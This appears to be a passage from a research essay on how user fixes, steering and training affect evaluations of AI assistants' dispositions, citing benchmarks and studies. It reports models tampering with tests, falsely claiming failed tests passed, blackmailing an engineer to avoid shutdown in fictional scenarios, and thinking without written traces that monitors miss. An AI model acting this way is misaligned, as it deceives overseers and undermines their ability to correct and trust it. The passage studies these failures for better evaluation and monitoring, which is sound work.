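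These effects probably overstate what happens in ordinary use, since the effective steering was about ten times as strong as the natural rise before a model cheated. The method is also less specific in some models. In GPT-OSS-20B, steering away from task badness cut cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but steering along one of two random directions cut it further.

A fall in these internal signs does not always mean the model is behaving better. In Qwen, task badness rose over the turns before the model tampered with a test, then dropped close to the level of runs on a solvable task. Task badness stayed high in runs where the model kept failing without cheating. A monitor that checked only for signs of strain at the end of a run would have rated the cheating runs as healthier than the honest ones.

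Stronger steering stopped the cheating but caused a different problem. The table shows how often Qwen cheated on the same task at three steering strengths, and how often it pointed out the contradiction when the software rejected its work. The last column covers only the runs in which it did not cheat.

| Strength of steering away from task badness | Runs with cheating | Rejections after which it noted the contradiction |
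|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| 0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% |

At the highest strength, the model stopped breaking the rule about editing tests, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even when the output showed that it had failed. The same model succeeded in all 20 runs on the solvable version of the task, so an evaluation that included no failures would have missed the false reports.

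## Do fixes made in a conversation hide or reveal a model's dispositions?

A fix can hide or reveal a model's dispositions, depending on what an evaluator compares. An evaluator who sees only the repaired conversation may mistake the effect of the user's help for the assistant's own habits. Comparing the same assistant's work with and without that help can show both what it usually does and what it is able to do.

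### A disposition as a set of rates

A disposition covers many contexts, so one way to describe it is to give the model's rate of some behavior in each. In an invented example, the coding assistant checks its results before reporting success in 40% of new conversations, 30% of conversations with an unresolved error, and 90% of conversations in which the user has told it to check. Together, the three rates describe one disposition. Telling the assistant to check moves it into a context with a higher rate but doesn't change the rates themselves.

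The overall rate at which an assistant checks its results depends on how often each context occurs. Suppose it checks in 90% of conversations where users give the instruction and in 40% of those where they don't and nothing has gone wrong. If 5% of conversations are of the first kind and the rest are of the second, the overall rate is 42.5% (0.95 × 40% + 0.05 × 90%). An evaluator who looked only at conversations with the instruction would report 90%.

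Small changes in context can change a model's behavior even when its weights stay the same. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional scenario where an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. A test with only one name would have missed this difference.

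### How a fix could hide a problem

If the user corrects the wrong path and gets the right totals, a reviewer who checks only the final answer will count the conversation as a success, and the user has less reason to complain to the developer. But the next conversation begins without the correction, and the assistant is as likely as before to report success without checking. The developer could therefore see good results and few complaints even though the rate of false reports hasn't changed.

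The claim about new conversations is the best supported part of this argument, since nearly all of the persistent errors in Tran's tests remained in new chats. The claim about complaints is a guess, because nobody appears to have measured how often users report errors they have already repaired. A user who has just traced a wrong path may describe the problem better than one who gave up.

A repaired transcript also still contains the failure, so the repair hides it only from someone who reads just the end. Yang and colleagues collected false claims by looking for cases where coding agents backed down after a user challenged them, so developers can use users' corrections to find errors.

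Some fixes remove evidence of a model's dispositions. Rewinding a conversation drops the failed attempt from the version that continues. A standing instruction to check every path may prevent the error in that user's project, which is good for the user but leaves the developer no error to find there. Reassurance can remove expressions of frustration. It made Gemma 3's replies less frustrated, but whether the model's conduct improved was not tested.

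A developer may also build the instruction into a product, so that every conversation starts with it. Tests of that product should then include the instruction, but the results would not apply to another product that runs the same model with different instructions.

### How a fix could reveal an unused ability

If one sentence from the user makes the assistant check the path, the assistant was already able to check it. The fix therefore rules out inability as the explanation for the original failure and leaves the possibility that the assistant usually doesn't check.

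The amount of help a model needs to change its behavior is also evidence about its dispositions. On the Bayesian account, a model that starts further from a behavior needs more evidence before it shows that behavior. Two assistants with different dispositions might get the same score on an ordinary test because both fail to report errors honestly, but one might need a short reminder to start doing so and the other ten examples.

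Models sometimes correct errors without help. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025), seven models each wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem. Another model then inserted an error, for example by moving a decimal point or replacing multiplication with division. The original model continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it, without being told about the error or asked to check for one.

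In one problem, a worker earned 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, and the planted error changed this to 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B first calculated an overtime rate of $15 an hour, then wrote that the problem's multiplier was 1.2 and corrected the rate to $12. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K school mathematics problems that six of the models solved. The last column comes from a version in which a different model wrote the opening.

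| Model | No planted error | Error in the model's own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

Llama 3.3 70B could solve almost all of these problems, and the correct figures were still in the prompt, but it reached the right answer less than half the time once its reasoning contained an error. This suggests that the model often doesn't use an ability it has. Silver and colleagues did not test asking the model to check, however, so their results don't show how much asking would help. They also point out that planted errors may be easier to notice than a model's own.

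QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, which their developers trained to reason at length, recovered far more often than most of the other models. DeepSeek-R1 is also much larger, but QwQ is close in size to Gemma 2 27B and solved over five times as many problems after an error in its own opening. QwQ's result fell from 66.4% to 24.0% when another model had written the opening, so either figure alone would misrepresent how well it corrects errors. Silver and colleagues suggest that its self-checking depends on a familiar style of text.

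### Tool failures with and without a warning

A more direct test gives a model the same failures with and without a hint. ToolMaze, the benchmark on which Woo and colleagues later tried their recovery guidance, includes such a comparison. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built ToolMaze from 400 tasks that require a chain of simulated tools, such as a stock-price lookup followed by a currency conversion, and made tools fail at chosen points.

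A failure could be visible, like an error code, or hidden, like a negative stock count. It could also be temporary or permanent. To succeed, the agent had to try again, switch to another tool or, if no alternative existed, stop. Each model ran once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that warned of possible tool failures and outlined ways to recover. This hint is a stated rule because it gives no example of recovery.

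The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over the four kinds of failure. The last column shows how much of the gap the hint closed between the ordinary prompt with failures and the same prompt without them.

| Model | No failure | Failure, ordinary prompt | Failure, prompt with hint | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 26.4 | 46.3 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 21.9 | 42.0 | 36% |
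| GPT-5.5 | 70.0 | 31.2 | 43.6 | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8 | 31.1 | 40.8 | 25% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5 | 19.0 | 21.9 | 8% |

An evaluator who saw only results from the ordinary prompt would rank Claude Sonnet 4.6 well below GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With the hint, the three perform nearly equally well, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 evidently had more recovery ability than it used by default. The hint helped MiniMax-M2.7 much less, but we can't tell from a failed fix whether the model had less unused ability or this wording did not bring it out.

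The results differed by kind of failure, which the average does not show. When the failure was visible and temporary, the hint raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 49.0% to 75.5%, about as high as when nothing failed. The model could therefore make up nearly all of the original shortfall once warned. When the failure was hidden and temporary, the rate rose only from 5.8% to 27.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more from the hint on these failures (6.8% to 43.3%) but still fell well short of its normal rate.

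These gains may not show unused ability, because a prompt that outlines ways to recover gives the model something new as well as reminding it of what it can do. This objection is weaker here than it would be if the prompt had named a missing folder, because the warning was general and the model still had to find the faulty tool. The evidence would be stronger if a bare warning, without the strategies, had the same effect.

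Across six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 17.9 percentage point rise in task success when nothing failed, but only a 4.9 point rise in the rate of recovery from failures. Six models from different developers are too few for a precise estimate. But if recovery does lag behind general ability, increasing model size alone may not close the gap between what a model can do and what it does after a failure.

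### When text brings back bad behavior

Text in the input can also bring out unwanted tendencies in a model. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) found that post-training made unwanted behavior less likely at the start of a conversation, but that enough examples could bring it back. In Bayesian terms, the training had lowered the prior probability of the behavior without removing the model's ability to learn it from examples. Arora and colleagues did not claim to prove that models are Bayesian, since other formulas fitted their results about as well.

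The finding limits what an evaluator can conclude from a record of good behavior. An assistant that behaves well after a guided recovery has shown that it can do so, but it might still behave badly after a different history. The finding also means that post-training and a user's correction can both produce good conduct in a model that can still behave badly.

An evaluator needs results from both before and after a local fix to learn anything from it. A repaired conversation usually supplies one of each. The assistant's response before the message that prompted the fix is a sample of its behavior without the user's help. Everything afterward was produced in a different context, so a single score for the whole conversation mixes behavior with and without that help.

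### Why the rate of success matters

A model may do better with a fix than without one in most comparisons and still fail most of the time either way, so an evaluator who records only which result was better can miss how often the model fails.

*Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves a strict version of this. Suppose one assistant reports errors honestly with probability 0.9 after a recovery and 0.8 without one, while a second does so with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. An evaluator runs both conditions once per round and records only which condition has produced more honest reports so far, or that they are tied. Both assistants will produce any given record with the same probability, however many rounds the evaluator runs.

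The proof turns successes into failures and swaps the two conditions. Let Y₁ be 1 if the assistant succeeds after a recovery and 0 if it fails, and let Y₂ be the same without a recovery. Now define two new outcomes:

Z₁ = 1 − Y₂ and Z₂ = 1 − Y₁

Since Z₁ − Z₂ = Y₁ − Y₂, one condition's lead over the other is the same for both assistants in every round. But if Y₁ and Y₂ have success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, then Z₁ and Z₂ have success probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. A record of leads and ties therefore can't distinguish the good assistant from the bad one. The average success rate over both conditions can, because it is 0.85 for the good assistant and 0.15 for the bad one. Adding and subtracting half the gap of 0.1 then gives each assistant's original rates. The proof assumes that each outcome is either a success or a failure, that outcomes are independent, and that the two conditions require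 the same resources.

Xu and colleagues then showed that such records can be misleading. They took 12 saved states in which an agent had already failed a command-line task and had three GPT-5.6 models try three recovery actions from each: retrying, verifying the current result, and handing over to a new agent. Set agreement, a common measure of stability, is how often independent sets of runs give the same best action or the same tie. For the model Luna, with one run per action, agreement was 85.4% and the success rate was 1.4%. Every case of agreement was a tie in which all the actions had failed in both sets of runs.

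The test itself partly explains the low success rate. In 487 of the 864 runs across the three models, the model did not follow the required protocol, so these runs are poor evidence of how well GPT-5.6 recovers from errors. They still illustrate the flaw in the measure, because it counted protocol failures toward agreement like any other failures.

Agreement can also be low even when recovery works. On planning tasks, agreement for the model Terra fell from 40.4% with one run per action to 8.3% with four because the extra runs broke ties, but its success rate stayed at about 76%.

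### The missing experiment

An experiment that randomly assigns a recovery could start by saving a conversation just before a failure occurs, then making five copies that differ only in their earlier history:

- **No error:** ordinary work of the same length.
- **Unresolved error:** a wrong path and a false report of success, which nobody corrects.
- **Self-recovery:** the same error, which the assistant notices and repairs.
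- **Guided recovery:** the same error, which the assistant repairs after the user tells it to admit the failure, check the path and run the script again.
- **Stated rule:** ordinary work, plus an instruction from the user to admit, check and rerun whenever something fails.

Each copy would then face the same later failure, which would be a second wrong path in some conversations and a web service timeout in others. The failure could come two turns after the earlier episode, 50 turns after, or after a summary has replaced the original text. Random assignment would avoid the problem with ReInBench, where easy errors and capable agents could explain the pattern.

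The second wrong path in the histories should involve a different folder, so that the assistant can't succeed by copying. The researchers should restore the files to the same state in every copy, so that an unresolved error doesn't make the later task harder. The inserted recoveries should come from the same model, because QwQ's trouble with another model's text shows how much unfamiliar writing can change the result. The researchers would also need many different recoveries, since one example may work unusually well or badly.

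Researchers could score each part of the failure response separately, including composure. They could also include later tasks that succeed, to check whether the assistant had started to report failures that never happened.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Unresolved error and no error | The effect of leaving a failure in the history |
| Self-recovery and unresolved error | The effect of the repair, with the same failure in the history |
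| Self-recovery and no error | The net effect of failing and recovering |
| Guided recovery and self-recovery | The effect of having the user direct the repair |
| Guided recovery and stated rule | What the failure and repair add to the user's instruction |

If both kinds of recovery improve the response to a second wrong path but not to a timeout, the assistant has learned something about paths and little about failure in general. If the stated rule works as well as a guided recovery, the instruction probably causes the improvement, and users could give it before anything goes wrong. If a self-recovery does no better than an unresolved error, the repair has not offset whatever effect the error had. Users would have to repeat the correction if the improvement were large after two turns but absent after 50.

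Finally, the researchers would measure the default rate by giving the model the same failure in a fresh conversation with memory switched off. The difference between that rate and the rate after a guided recovery is how far a repaired conversation would mislead an evaluator. In the invented figures above, it would be 50 percentage points if the correction kept the rate of checking at 90%, and zero if the rate fell straight back to 40%. Repeating the fresh conversation with memory switched on would show how much the stored notes carry over.

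The experiment would have to be large. By the usual standards (5% significance and 80% power), distinguishing a rate of 60% from one of 50% takes about 390 conversations per group. Five histories, two types of later failure and three distances make 30 groups, or about 11,700 conversations. Distinguishing 55% from 50% would take four times as many. Xu and colleagues make a similar point using a stricter rule, under which they name a best action only when they can guarantee a low risk of error. When the gap was 40 percentage points, 128 runs per action were enough to name the best one in 97.9% of trials, but when the gap was 6 points, even 512 runs were enough in fewer than 0.1%.

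### Is training a surer fix?

Training changes the weights, so it also affects conversations in which nobody has corrected anything. DeepSeek-R1's results suggest that training can make self-correction a model's usual behavior rather than an occasional one. But the effects of training can also be as narrow as those of a fix made in a single conversation.

Kutasov and colleagues, at Anthropic, wanted to stop Claude models from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation. The rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a larger set of such examples, to about 1%.

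This training hardly improved the model's conduct in other situations. Misbehavior did not fall in a broader set of automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. This extends the argument that fixes hide problems. A user's correction can make one conversation unrepresentative of the model's dispositions, and this kind of training can do the same to every test that resembles the training data.

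Other training carried over better. In one dataset, the assistant advised users who faced ethical dilemmas and never had to resist temptation itself. Training on about 3 million tokens of this data matched the results of training on 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the model did better in the broader audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehavior rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's statement of its values. In a separate experiment, training on documents about those values and on stories of well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

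By analogy, an assistant trained on hundreds of repaired wrong paths might pass every test involving a wrong path but still misreport timeouts. Training on examples that explain why an assistant should check and report its failures might generalize to more kinds of failure. But Kutasov and colleagues did not study recovery from errors, and they worked mainly with two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They also say their tests can't rule out harmful behavior in situations the tests don't cover.

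Fixes made through training can generalize. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and excessive agreement with users. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. All ten problems already had public benchmarks that the agents could use to improve their methods. To train better responses to repeated failure, a developer would first have to build a benchmark for it, and the experiment described above could be a starting point.

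Training on failures can also make a model worse at things the training didn't target. The version of Gemma 3 that broke the fewest rules in the identical-history test had become much worse at repairing errors. A developer would need to leave some types of error out of training, then test the model on them in fresh conversations with no correction in the input.

### What evaluators and monitors should record

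An evaluator should score the assistant's first response to an error before anyone helps, and keep that score separate from later ones. The evaluator should label later errors in the same conversation with their history, such as "after a guided recovery". If the evaluator tries several fixes, they should record the exact text of each one and include the results of those that failed, because reporting only the best would overstate how easily the model improves. The mildest fix that worked is also worth recording, since it roughly measures how far the default is from the desired behavior.

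Evaluations should report success rates with and without the fix. For evaluations that compare recovery actions, Xu and colleagues recommend reporting four figures: agreement, the share of comparisons in which everything failed, the average success rate across all actions, and the chosen action's success rate in runs not used to choose it. They also advise recording which saved state each run started from. When they shuffled the links between runs and saved states but left every action's results unchanged, 4 to 6 of 48 conclusions changed.

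A monitor of real conversations can treat each user correction as a report of a failure, even if the conversation ends well and the user never complains. It should divide the number of these failures by the number of conversations that began without a fix. It should also record any standing instructions or stored memories, and keep the abandoned part of a conversation when a user rewinds it. Otherwise, the assistant will look most reliable with the users who are best at repairing its errors.

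The assistant's own explanation is a weak substitute for these records, and it may become weaker. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's researchers increasingly worry that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems, because the model does more of its thinking without writing it down. They found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. An assistant could therefore skip a check, or decide to conceal a failure, and leave no trace of the decision in its text.

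Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to develop monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Such monitors would need to cover the whole conversation, because the warning sign that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues tracked faded once the model had cheated. A simpler safeguard is to compare what the assistant reports with what its tools returned. In the invented case, the date on the sales file would show that the report was false, whether or not the user had noticed.
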